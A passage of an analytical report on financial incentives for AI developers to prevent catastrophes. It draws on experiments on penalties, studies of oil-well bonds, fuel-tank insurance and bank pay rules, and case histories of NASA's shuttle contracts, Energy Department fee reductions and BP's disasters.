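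Two experiments support using frequent, small penalties rather than rare, large ones. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 94 young adults played a game in which one action could trigger an attack on their points. For some, the action had a 10% chance of an attack that took 40% of their points, and for others, a 40% chance of an attack that took 10%. The average loss per attempt was 4% in both groups, but the groups differed in how well they learned to avoid the action. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, which reports a related experiment with more than 260 people, found more avoidance when punishment was mild and frequent than when it was severe and infrequent. The question is not settled, because other laboratory work on compliance with regulations has found severity to be the stronger deterrent.

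This gives a buyer another reason to prefer inspections. With the 20% chance of detection assumed earlier, a $500 million inspection penalty gives the same average incentive as a $50 billion penalty for a catastrophe. Over five years, the careless developer has a 67% chance of failing at least one inspection but only a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe. Managers who learn from experience would notice the inspection penalty much sooner.

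Frequent penalties can reduce safety if they are too high. *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) gave people a safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive of the risky options. A moderate tax led people to choose more safely, but a high tax made safety worse. Their explanation is that a high tax can make the taxed option usually worse than an even more dangerous one, so people who go by recent experience switch to the more dangerous option. Similarly, a heavy fine for releasing an untested model might lead a developer to use it widely inside the company instead, if the testing rule did not apply there.

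AI developers have a written description of the penalty and may also have gone years without incurring it. *Toward a general theoretical framework* warns that the two findings together do not predict what people do when they have both description and experience. A developer's lawyers may take the clause very seriously when the company signs, but its engineers may have stopped thinking about it five years later.

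### Subjects who cannot pay for the harm

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) reports an experiment that comes closer to the AI problem, since it combined an unlikely accident, a precaution that others could not see and an injurer who might be unable to pay. Students in Jena, Germany, first earned 40 units of money by doing sums. In each of five rounds, they had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and they could pay one unit to lower the chance to 1%. The whole sequence then ran a second time. The victim had either 30 units, which the injurer could always repay, or 50, which the injurer could not.

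| Liability rule | Share of decisions to take the precaution | When the injurer could pay in full | When the injurer could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 52% | 49% | 55% |
| Strict liability (always pay) | 67% | 69% | 65% |
| Negligence (pay only if careless) | 71% | 70% | 72% |

Both liability rules increased care, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. In theory, a selfish, risk-neutral student would never take the precaution without liability and would always take it under either rule. Students actually took it in half of their decisions without liability, so people may need less of an incentive than the formulas suggest. But they still skipped it in about 30% of decisions under liability, even though it was worth its cost to the injurer. Students who described themselves as risk-loving took it no more than half the time under any rule.

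The experiment did not test injurers who had too little to lose, so its apparent finding that being unable to pay for the harm does not reduce care may not apply to them. Taking care cost one unit and cut the risk by four percentage points, so under strict liability the formula B/Δλ requires a stake of 25 units. The students always had at least 35, so theory also predicted that the size of the harm would make no difference. A developer with 20 billion dollars that needs a stake of 50 billion has 40% of what is required, like a student with only 10 units, and no student had that little.

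Accidents were also much more common than AI catastrophes should be. A student who never took the precaution had a 23% chance of an accident in five rounds, compared with 1.5% in five years for the careless developer. Angelova and colleagues saw no trend in care over time, but their sequences were short. They describe an earlier 35-round experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter, in which subjects under strict liability took too much care at the beginning and too little by the end, while those under a well-set negligence rule stayed fairly steady. If developers behave similarly, a penalty for any catastrophe would become somewhat less effective during a long contract.

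None of these experiments tested how a firm with lawyers, investors and rivals responds to a loss that may never occur. Lawyers might correct the errors that individuals make about small probabilities, or find ways to limit what the firm would pay. Investors might demand caution, or replace managers who let a rival release first. The students who spent money on precautions did not risk losing customers to one another. The dealership trial did include competing firms, but they knew by the end of each month whether they had lost their bonus.

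## Statistical studies of contracts, bonds and insurance in use

Some researchers have studied real firms under existing contracts and insurance rules. In most cases the terms were not assigned at random, so the results are harder to interpret than an experiment's. For example, an airline that expects trouble with its engines may be especially keen to pay the maker based on how well they perform. Such contracts would then appear to reduce reliability even if they improved it.

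Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2012) studied data from a major maker of aircraft engines in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*. Some customers had time-and-materials contracts, under which they paid for labour and parts whenever an engine needed work, and others had performance-based contracts. The researchers used a two-stage statistical model that first estimated how customers chose their contracts, then accounted for that choice when estimating the effect on reliability. They found that reliability was 25% to 40% higher under performance-based contracts. If reliability means the average time between failures, that is 20% to 29% fewer failures. The results were consistent with the maker both scheduling maintenance more often and taking more care each time.

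This is better evidence than the US Navy's before-and-after figures. But it comes from a single manufacturer, and the correction works only if the model captures why customers chose as they did. Engine failures are also common enough for an airline to count, and most lead to repairs rather than a crash.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

Sealing an exhausted oil or gas well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Around the year 2000, two-fifths of Texas producers took in less than about $86,000 a year. A producer that small could pump a well dry, declare bankruptcy and leave the state to seal it.

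In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond or similar financial guarantee. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set the price according to a producer's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, so risky producers had to pay more to stay in business. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure the law's effects. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the regulator had assigned the renewal months, firms could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare the output of firms with and without bonds in the same month.

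In the smallest fifth of firms, 28% went out of business in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. In the largest fifth, the figure was 7% in both years. Small firms' wells, especially the productive ones, also changed hands more often than usual, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5% once they had bonds.

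Boomhower also found large improvements in environmental outcomes:

| Outcome | All firms | Smallest 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsealed wells left by departing firms, per lease | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | −69% | Not measured separately |

Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, are the closest thing in this study to a catastrophe. Before the law, Texas had slightly under one a month for every 100 active rigs. Blowouts then fell by 51% relative to neighbouring Louisiana, but the margin of error is so wide that the true fall could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100%. This evidence is the weakest of the three. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the estimate uses statewide totals and cannot show that small producers were responsible for the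 fall. It also counts the improvement from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before the first firm needed a bond.

The evidence on abandoned wells is more convincing. The number that departing firms left behind fell from about 16 a month to 3 just when the rule began to cover those firms. Louisiana had no similar drop. Boomhower also checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural amendments, such as allowing electronic filing.

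Bonds are often too small to cover the costs they are meant to secure. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that the bonds required by 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. Ho recommends varying the amount with features that affect the cost, such as a well's depth and its distance from groundwater.

A large firm can also avoid the cost of sealing an old well by selling it to a small firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later than those that had not, and wells that went to small firms were the least likely to have been sealed. Some of these sales may have had another reason, since a small firm with low costs can keep a poor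 well running for longer. Sellers also tend to get rid of their least valuable wells, which might have gone unsealed anyway.

An AI developer could do something similar by moving a risky model into a thinly funded subsidiary or licensing it to a start-up. A buyer or regulator that requires a bond should therefore attach the bond to the model, so that whoever takes over the model must replace the bond before running it.

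### Insurance for leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel tanks corrode and leak into the groundwater. In the late 1980s the US government began to require tank owners to show that they could cover at least $1 million in costs from a leak. Small stations protested that they could not afford private insurance, so many states set up funds to pay for leaks. An owner typically paid the fund $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or about to fail, and a tax on petrol covered the rest.

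By the mid-1990s, the funds that covered leaks from fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in these two states and in Indiana, which also kept its fund.

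| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs.

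That calculation assumes that without the reform, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with a higher rate and so had further to fall. If its rate without the reform had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been 3.50, and the reform would have prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large benefit.

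Private insurers gave tank owners a reason to prevent leaks. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year early saved about $3,300 in premiums and cost roughly $2,700 in financing. Some insurers refused to cover the oldest tanks. The surcharge after a leak was only 10% to 20% of the premium. Most of the incentive therefore came from features that insurers could check in advance, and owners faced it every year, whether or not a tank leaked.

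About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, which removed a larger share of their old tanks. The rest came from sites that closed. The sites Michigan closed had been more likely to leak, though it did not close more sites than its neighbours.

Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that private insurance merely led owners to hide leaks rather than prevent them, because failing to report a suspected leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day, inspectors visited about a third of sites each year in both Michigan and Illinois, and buyers of a station usually test the soil. They could not rule it out, however, because they had no direct count of unreported leaks. Installation dates were also missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, so the evidence on old tanks is less reliable than the overall leak rates.

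A more basic weakness is that only one state, Michigan, changed its system. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for other events that might have affected only Michigan. Yin and colleagues wanted someone to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

The state funds rarely refused to pay owners who broke the technical rules, although in principle they could have. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and that withholding it would leave the pollution in the ground. A public fund for AI victims would face the same pressure, since refusing to pay because the developer had been careless would hurt the victims. Charging careless developers more beforehand would be better.

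Fines have a related weakness, which is that a small firm can escape a fine for a leak by declaring bankruptcy, but it has to pay insurance premiums to stay open. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) uses this difference to explain the appeal of insurance.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks in banks

Rules on bankers' pay are meant to help prevent bank failures, which are rarer than leaks. In many countries, the deferral rules that followed the 2008 crisis also require banks to cancel a deferred bonus if serious losses or misconduct come to light before it is paid. Bankers call this cancellation "malus", as distinct from clawback.

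Malus appears much easier to use than clawbacks. British banks used malus to withhold £290 million in 2014, whereas banks had rarely used clawbacks when Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) reviewed the subject. Ruigrok and Lin (2023) warn in *Regulating Executive Remuneration at Swiss Global Systemically Important Banks* that legal, accounting and social obstacles make clawbacks difficult to enforce, and that chief executives may demand higher pay in return for accepting them. An AI buyer that can choose should hold the money back rather than plan to recover it later.

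It is less clear whether these rules made banks safer. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the pay code that Britain introduced in 2010. They measured systemic risk, meaning how much a firm adds to a crisis in the wider financial system and how much it would suffer in one. After 2010, this risk rose less for banks than for other British companies. More bank chief executives also left their jobs voluntarily. The comparison with other companies is weak because regulators were tightening many other rules for banks at the same time. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, point out that the benefit also disappears when British banks are compared with banks in the European Union or the United States.

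In the United States, regulators pressed banks from late 2009 to tie pay to longer-term results. Da, James and Palia (2025), in *Impact of Increased Regulatory Focus on CEO Pay and Bank Risk*, examined 216 banks from 2000 to 2019. They expected the pressure to be strongest on banks whose chief executives had gained most from volatile share prices. Those banks shifted more than others from ordinary stock options to shares that executives received only if they met performance targets. Their share prices then became less volatile, and their systemic risk fell.

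Da and colleagues conclude that the pay reforms reduced banks' risk. The timing fits, and they control for bank size, government bailouts and stress tests. But a regulator worried about a bank's pay was probably also worried about its lending, and pressure on lending could have reduced the risk on its own. Da and colleagues did not test clawbacks, which most of the banks had adopted earlier because of a 2002 law.

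The direct evidence on clawbacks is even thinner. In a master's thesis, *The impact of voluntary adoption of clawback provisions on the risk-taking behavior*, Zhang found that risk fell at financial firms after they adopted clawbacks. These firms chose to adopt them, perhaps because they had already decided to be more careful. The data also cover 2007 to 2012, when many financial firms were becoming less risky as the crisis passed.

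There is better evidence that banks rearrange pay when regulators restrict one part of it. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) uses confidential records on senior staff and other risk-takers at six large British banks. In 2016, Britain lengthened the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some of these people but not for others. Total pay rose that year by 8.9% for those affected and 6.8% for the rest. Banks also cut the share of the affected group's bonuses deferred beyond the legal minimum from 4.7% to 2.2%, a much larger drop than for the rest.

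The extra pay was more than enough to compensate the affected staff for the delay, so it may also have compensated them for a greater risk of losing the money. Promotions are another possible explanation, because the affected staff were more senior and Sakalauskaite and Harris could not see who had changed jobs. Some of the staff also took on new legal responsibilities in the same year.

A separate rule limited bonuses to twice fixed pay. When a banker came close to the limit, the bank raised that banker's fixed pay the following year by about 5% more than that of similar colleagues, and total pay growth did not slow. This worked against the rule's purpose, since a bank cannot defer or cancel salary it has already paid. Britain removed the limit in 2023. De Angelis and colleagues found that fixed pay for top managers then fell by 15% relative to European Union banks, while bonuses and other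 variable pay rose by 32%.

They found little sign that removing the limit made extreme losses more likely, although British banks borrowed more and their shares became more sensitive to the wider market. A two-year follow-up may be too short to reveal a rise in extreme losses. There is weak evidence that the price of insuring the banks' debt began to drift upwards in early 2025.

British regulators have also since shortened the required deferral periods, partly to reverse a drift towards fixed pay that they attributed to the earlier deferral rules, according to ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* (2025). Sakalauskaite and Harris had looked for such a shift after the 2016 change and found none, so the limit on bonuses may have been the larger cause. Either way, these findings support the warning by Hoffmann and colleagues that a bank can adjust the rest of a pay package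 when regulators force it to defer bonuses.

### Which results carry over to AI developers

In each of these industries, researchers had something they could count or measure often. Michigan had more than six leaks a year for every 100 sites. The bank studies inferred the risk of a disaster mostly from share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt, which move every day. These studies show that financial terms can change how much care firms take, but they cannot show that the same terms prevent a kind of event that nobody has yet observed.

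A similar study of AI catastrophes would be impossible. Suppose researchers compared two groups of developers with the failure rates in the running example, 0.1% a year with precautions and 0.3% without. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 7,800 developer-years in each group. With ten developers in each group, the study would take 780 years. Michigan's 26,000 fuel sites accumulated 7,800 site-years in less than four months.

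The Texas finding about which firms leave the market applies best to AI, because it depends on whether firms can pay for harm, not on how often harm occurs. A bond requirement for AI would probably mainly affect developers with little to lose. The leading AI companies are more like the largest fifth of Texas producers, whose exit rate hardly changed. A bond that is small compared with their market value would add little to what they already stand to lose. The requirement would be more useful if small firms became able to build or modify dangerous systems cheaply, and it would need to cover sales and licences from the start.

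Michigan's experience supports charging developers every year for missing precautions instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Annual charges can work even if failures are rare, as long as someone can tell which precautions matter. Engineers knew that old steel tanks leak, and insurers had claims to show how much. A buyer can check whether a developer restricts access to its model's parameters, but has no record of thousands of thefts to show what that control is worth. The buyer could still use the developer's cost to set a price high enough to make the control worth installing, but it might end up paying for precautions that do little good.

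The findings on bankers' pay apply fairly directly to AI executives, who also have valuable skills and other job offers. If a regulator required a developer to defer release bonuses, the developer might raise salaries or grant more shares that executives could sell immediately. The rule should therefore cover the whole pay package. The evidence that such a rule would reduce catastrophic risk is much weaker than the evidence that companies would try to work around it.

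The aircraft engine study is the best guide to ordinary AI outages, which customers can count and developers can reduce through maintenance. A buyer could reasonably expect a performance-based contract to improve uptime, but the 25% to 40% gain for engines does not predict how large the gain would be for software.

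## Case histories of contracts that put a price on catastrophe

Few buyers have specified in a contract what a catastrophe would cost their supplier. NASA did so for the space shuttle, and the US Energy Department still does for the companies that run its nuclear sites. Serious accidents happened under both agencies' contracts, so we can see what each agency did when it was due to collect.

### Challenger and the $10 million clause

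On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket motors, which Morton Thiokol made. The company's contract let NASA cut its fee by $10 million after a "category I" failure, meaning the loss of a life or of the shuttle, according to GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors. That penalty was less than a tenth of one percent of the $12 billion that the recovery from the accident cost the country, by an official estimate cited in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

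NASA reimbursed Thiokol's costs and paid it a fee. If Thiokol finished below the target cost, it kept 60% of the saving. If it went over, NASA could deduct up to 40% of the excess from its fee. In January 1986, Thiokol expected to finish $18 million under target. Its share would have been $10.8 million, slightly more than the penalty for losing a shuttle. A $25 million overrun could have reduced its fee by as much as that penalty.

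The contract also rewarded success. Thiokol's fee would rise by 12.5% if all the motors worked. The company had received $2.4 million for the first seven sets, compared with $6.9 million for its cost savings. Later in 1986, a House of Representatives committee complained that NASA's contract incentives mostly emphasized cost and schedule rather than safety and quality.

These terms depended on whether the motors worked, but there were earlier signs of trouble. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in a motor joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in *An Accident Rooted in History* that as the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was cheap, even though the agency's evaluators ranked the company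 last of four for design and development.

A larger penalty probably would not have prevented the Challenger accident. NASA was already reimbursing Thiokol for work on a better joint and paying it a fee for that work, so the redesign itself did not reduce the company's profits. The managers' main error was believing that the joint was safe enough to keep flying. In terms of the earlier formula, they underestimated Δλ, so a larger penalty would probably have had little effect on them because they did not expect to pay it.

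### Why NASA settled

To apply the clause, NASA had to show that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications. Its lawyers thought they could, because the joint did not work at every temperature the contract required. But they expected Thiokol to reply that the temperature requirements were ambiguous, that NASA had launched outside them, or that NASA had waived them by accepting the design. Thiokol could also claim that NASA had put it under economic pressure to recommend the launch, since the two were negotiating the next production contract.

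NASA also considered demanding that Thiokol replace the destroyed hardware, possibly including the shuttle, at its own expense. It decided to negotiate instead, because the outcome of a court case was uncertain and a long one might harm the space programme. In February 1987 Thiokol agreed to give up $10 million, the full amount in the clause, "voluntarily", and NASA agreed not to make the formal finding of responsibility that would have justified taking it. NASA officials told GAO that they had concluded that Thiokol was to blame.

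Estimated contract costs then rose from $594.1 million to $1,367 million. The new total included $505.1 million for redesign and recovery work, which NASA reimbursed without paying a fee. NASA paid a fee of about 6.2% of costs for other work soon after the accident. At that rate, Thiokol would have earned about $31 million on the redesign and recovery work. Forgoing that fee may have been a bigger concession than the $10 million reduction, although the company would not have had the work without the accident. Even after the reduction, Thiokol's maximum fee rose from $84.4 million to $86 million.

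Thiokol had been the only supplier of the motors since 1973. In January 1986 NASA announced a plan to find a second supplier, but suspended it a few days later because of the accident, according to GAO's *Follow-up Evaluation of NASA's Solid Rocket Motor Procurement* (1989). In 1989 NASA planned to buy another 142 motors from Thiokol, without competition, for $2.3 billion, which is 230 times the penalty. NASA invited other firms to compete for a more advanced motor, but Thiokol's successor was still supplying the shuttle in 2003.

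NASA's other changes were probably more useful than the penalty. It began to base part of Thiokol's fee on its own assessments of quality and reliability, and there were many more inspections at the factory. By 2003 the motor contract no longer rewarded the company for finishing below the target cost, because NASA officials feared that further staff cuts would make the shuttle more dangerous. Holmström recommends this remedy for work that is hard to measure.

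### Columbia and the loss of six months' fees

In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation, without competitive bidding, to United Space Alliance, a joint venture that Boeing and Lockheed Martin owned by the end of that year. The contract's total value had reached $12.8 billion by July 2003, when the Congressional Budget Office (2003) reviewed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003) details the several kinds of fee the company could earn.

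| Fee | How the company earned it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Award fee | NASA's scores every six months for management, safety, quality and other matters | Up to about $500 million in the first six years |
| Performance fee | Launching on time and completing missions successfully | About $207 million received |
| Cost incentive | Keeping 35 cents of each dollar saved below the target cost | $178 million at target |

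On paper, this contract put safety first. The company could earn money for cutting costs only if it exceeded expectations for safety. If NASA found the company responsible for a death or the loss of a shuttle during a mission, the company would lose all its fees for that six-month period.

Averaging could hide low scores. About a dozen NASA managers each scored a different part of the work, and NASA averaged the scores, weighted by each part's share of the budget. An overall score below 61 would have meant no award fee. In 2000 the manager for vehicle engineering gave the company 60, citing poor oversight of an overhaul of Columbia and corrosion that its inspectors had missed. Corrosion did not cause the later accident. The other scores raised the average, and the company received more than $21 million for the half-year. Over six years the managers gave 24 scores below 80, but the final score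 was never below 80.

NASA has also let later success make up for earlier poor performance. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Use of Award-Fee Contracts* (2013) describes a builder of a scientific instrument that earned only 84% of the available fee during development because of delays and rising costs. NASA raised the figure to 95% in a final review, once the instrument was working well in orbit. The inspector general suggested using final reviews only to reduce fees after a catastrophic failure, but NASA disagreed. Excusing earlier lapses when a mission succeeds is especially unsuitable where catastrophes are rare, because even a careless contractor's missions will nearly always succeed.

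Columbia disintegrated on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from its external fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. The accident board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, so it would have been hard to hold one contractor responsible. NASA and the contractor, United Space Alliance, again reached an agreement. The company offered to reduce its fees for the six-month period that included the accident so that nobody would benefit from the tragedy, its chief executive told employees in McCulley (2004), *Note to USA employees regarding performance fee decision*. NASA accepted in a letter, reasoning that the company was an integral part of the team responsible for the crew's safety. It also praised the company's successes during those six months, "notwithstanding the loss of Columbia".

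McCulley gave no figure for the reduction. The award fee had recently been about $23 million per half-year and performance fees had averaged about $17 million, so the company probably had around $40 million to lose, about 5% of the contract's value for six months. An analyst quoted in Fox News' *Contractors in the Spotlight After NASA Shuttle Disaster* had expected the main shuttle contractors to avoid a major financial loss. In 2006 NASA gave United Space Alliance a new contract, initially worth $1.1 billion, to run the shuttle until 2010 (Satellite Today, *NASA Gives Boeing-Lockheed Firm $1.1 Billion Shuttle Contract*, 2006).

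NASA might have been unable to collect a much larger penalty, because United Space Alliance was a limited liability company. Its owners, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, could have paid far more, but they would have been liable only if NASA had made them guarantee the joint venture's obligations.

### The missing clause for Columbia's fuel tank

After Challenger, NASA began to put catastrophe clauses into its contracts for fuel tanks, but the contract that covered Columbia's tank had none. Lockheed Martin, which made the tank, had asked for considerably higher fees to accept one, and NASA's negotiators decided it was not worth the price.

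The expected cost of such a clause was small. By the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle had flown 113 times, with one loss that began with the tank. At that rate, a $10 million penalty would cost Lockheed Martin an average of about $90,000 per tank. If the company wanted much more than this to accept the clause, it may have been worried about its reputation or about unfair blame, or it may have known that NASA had nowhere else to buy tanks.

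The next tank contract did include a clause, which cut the fee by $5 million or $10 million depending on the type of failure. The contract also paid about $347,000 for delivering a tank on time, almost exactly as much as for a successful launch and flight combined. Because a tank might be stored for a long time, NASA paid the bonus for a successful flight once the tank had gone unused for 12 months. The supplier could therefore collect it before anyone knew whether the tank was safe.

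### The Energy Department's sliding scale

The US Energy Department hires companies to run its nuclear laboratories and waste sites, reimburses their costs and pays them a fee based on performance. If a company breaks safety or security rules, the department can take back part of the fee it has earned. *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), the current version of the contract clause, bases the reduction on how serious the failure was.

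| Degree of failure | Example | Reduction in earned fee |
|---|---|---|
| First | A failure that causes, or could reasonably be expected to cause, death or serious injury | 26% to 100% |
| Second | A breakdown of the safety management system, or a near miss that leads to a federal investigation | 11% to 26% |
| Third | Not correcting known problems, or not telling the department about them | Up to 11% |

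This clause suits rare catastrophes better than NASA's because the department can cut the fee after a near miss or a dangerous breach of the rules, without waiting for a catastrophe. Concealment can also count as a serious failure. For example, a company that does not promptly report the loss of top-secret nuclear data commits a first-degree failure even if nobody misuses the data. A company that finds and reports its own mistake may receive a smaller reduction.

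The department's contracting officer also decides the amount of the reduction alone, so the company cannot delay it by refusing to agree. An official who depends on a contractor may be tempted to waive a reduction, so the rules for a related clause, also headed *Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives*, require a senior official's agreement both to make a reduction and to forgo one that would otherwise be due. But the total reduction cannot exceed the fee the company earned in that period.

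In February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory burst open in an underground store in New Mexico. The Department of Energy found that the laboratory's operator had committed a first-degree failure and cut its fee for the year to $6.25 million, out of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). The clause that allows such cuts had nearly the same percentages in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) as it has today.

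The same company had exceeded expectations in its main job, managing the nuclear weapons programme. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated that work "very good" and the company's operations "unsatisfactory". The company's good marks did not protect its fee, whereas United Space Alliance's had in 2000.

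The operator also lost the chance to add a year to its contract, as Nartker and Jacobson (2015) reported in *Los Alamos Contractor Takes Massive FY 2014 Fee Hit*. NukeWatch, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, reported in *More WIPP Fallout* that the government also cancelled an extension it had already granted. If the available fee had stayed at $63.4 million a year, those two years could have brought the operator up to $127 million in future fees, more than twice the fee reduction.

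The reduction was much smaller for Nuclear Waste Partnership, which ran the underground store. A fire earlier that month and the burst drum had closed the site for most of the year, so the company missed many of its ordinary targets. The Department of Energy's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard* shows that the company earned only $1,425,750 of a possible $8.2 million before the department applied the clause. The department cut that amount by 25%, restored $53,219 for progress on the recovery, and then halved the result, leaving a final fee of $561,266.

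The clause therefore cost the company about $860,000, while the release of radiation had cost an estimated $23.5 million by August 2014. The department still rated the company's work on environment, safety and health as "satisfactory" for the year and awarded half of the fee available for it. A percentage reduction has little effect when an accident has already eliminated most of the fee, so a buyer could calculate the reduction from the maximum fee instead of the amount earned.

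An AI buyer could copy the sliding scale, but it would need to account for who pays for safety. The Energy Department reimburses its contractors' spending on safety, so the fee only has to outweigh the delay and inconvenience of taking care. A developer that sells tokens at a fixed price pays for its own precautions. Suppose $20 million of a $200 million contract is a fee that the developer can lose. Even with the 20% chance of detection assumed earlier, the developer would spend at most $4 million a year to protect that fee, which is 4% of what the precautions in the running example cost.

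### Good injury records before two BP disasters

The Energy Department's near-miss rule works only if the near misses are related to the disaster the buyer fears. Two accidents at BP show the risk of measuring safety by something else.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent and caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as evidence that it was safe. This rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme in 2003 and 2004. The injury rate mostly reflects common accidents, such as falls and cuts, and is a poor guide to whether a tower might overflow.

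Earlier vapour releases were a better warning sign than injury rates. The board found that flammable vapour had escaped from the same vent in at least eight incidents over the previous decade. A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for good control of major hazards at all five of its American refineries.

The same confusion arose on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean. On 20 April 2010 a blowout killed 11 workers and began the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work, and managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew. The presidential commission on the spill found that the crew and BP's staff had misread a pressure test that should have warned them hours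 before the blowout. It also found that many of the decisions that increased the risk had saved the companies time and money.

In 2011, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and paid executives bonuses based partly on that result. After public criticism, senior executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. NASA's contract for shuttle fuel tanks similarly tied a safety bonus to workplace accidents and incidents.

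These bonuses rewarded the measurable part of safety at the expense of the rest. For AI, the equivalent of an injury count might be the number of rude or offensive answers a model gives. A developer could reduce that number every year without making the model's parameters harder to steal. Before tying payment to any warning sign, a buyer should ask for a plausible account of how the sign could lead to the catastrophe, as escaping vapour plainly could at Texas City.

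BP's experience is also a warning against relying on a large stake alone. The spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion, more than the $50 billion stake in the running example, and the company was rich enough to pay. The prospect of such a loss should have justified great caution. But the people on the rig believed the well was sealed, just as the managers at NASA and Thiokol had believed the joint was safe enough.

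### Small penalties, disputed causes and captive buyers

In the NASA and Energy Department cases, the contractors lost little compared with either the value of their work or the harm.

| Contractor | Loss under the clause or settlement | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | $10 million | $1,367 million contract; $12 billion national cost |
| United Space Alliance | About $40 million (estimate) | $12.8 billion contract |
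| Los Alamos operator | $57 million, plus contract years | $63.4 million available fee |
| Nuclear Waste Partnership | $0.9 million | $8.2 million available fee; at least $23.5 million in costs |

The reductions for the nuclear contractors look larger because the table compares them with fees, not with total spending. A fee is nevertheless what a contractor has to show for its work after costs, so losing 90% of it gets managers' attention. It is still a small stake for preventing a catastrophe. (The law on nuclear accidents handles the much larger claims of victims separately.)

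Disputes over the cause made NASA's clauses harder to use. NASA had also made serious mistakes in both shuttle accidents, so any formal finding against the contractor would have invited an argument about NASA's own conduct. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a federal court took more than four years to divide the fault, assigning 67% to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. An AI catastrophe could involve a developer, an agency that deployed the model carelessly and a criminal who misused it. A contract should therefore name an independent investigator in advance and state what happens if several parties are at fault. Strict liability would avoid most of these disputes.

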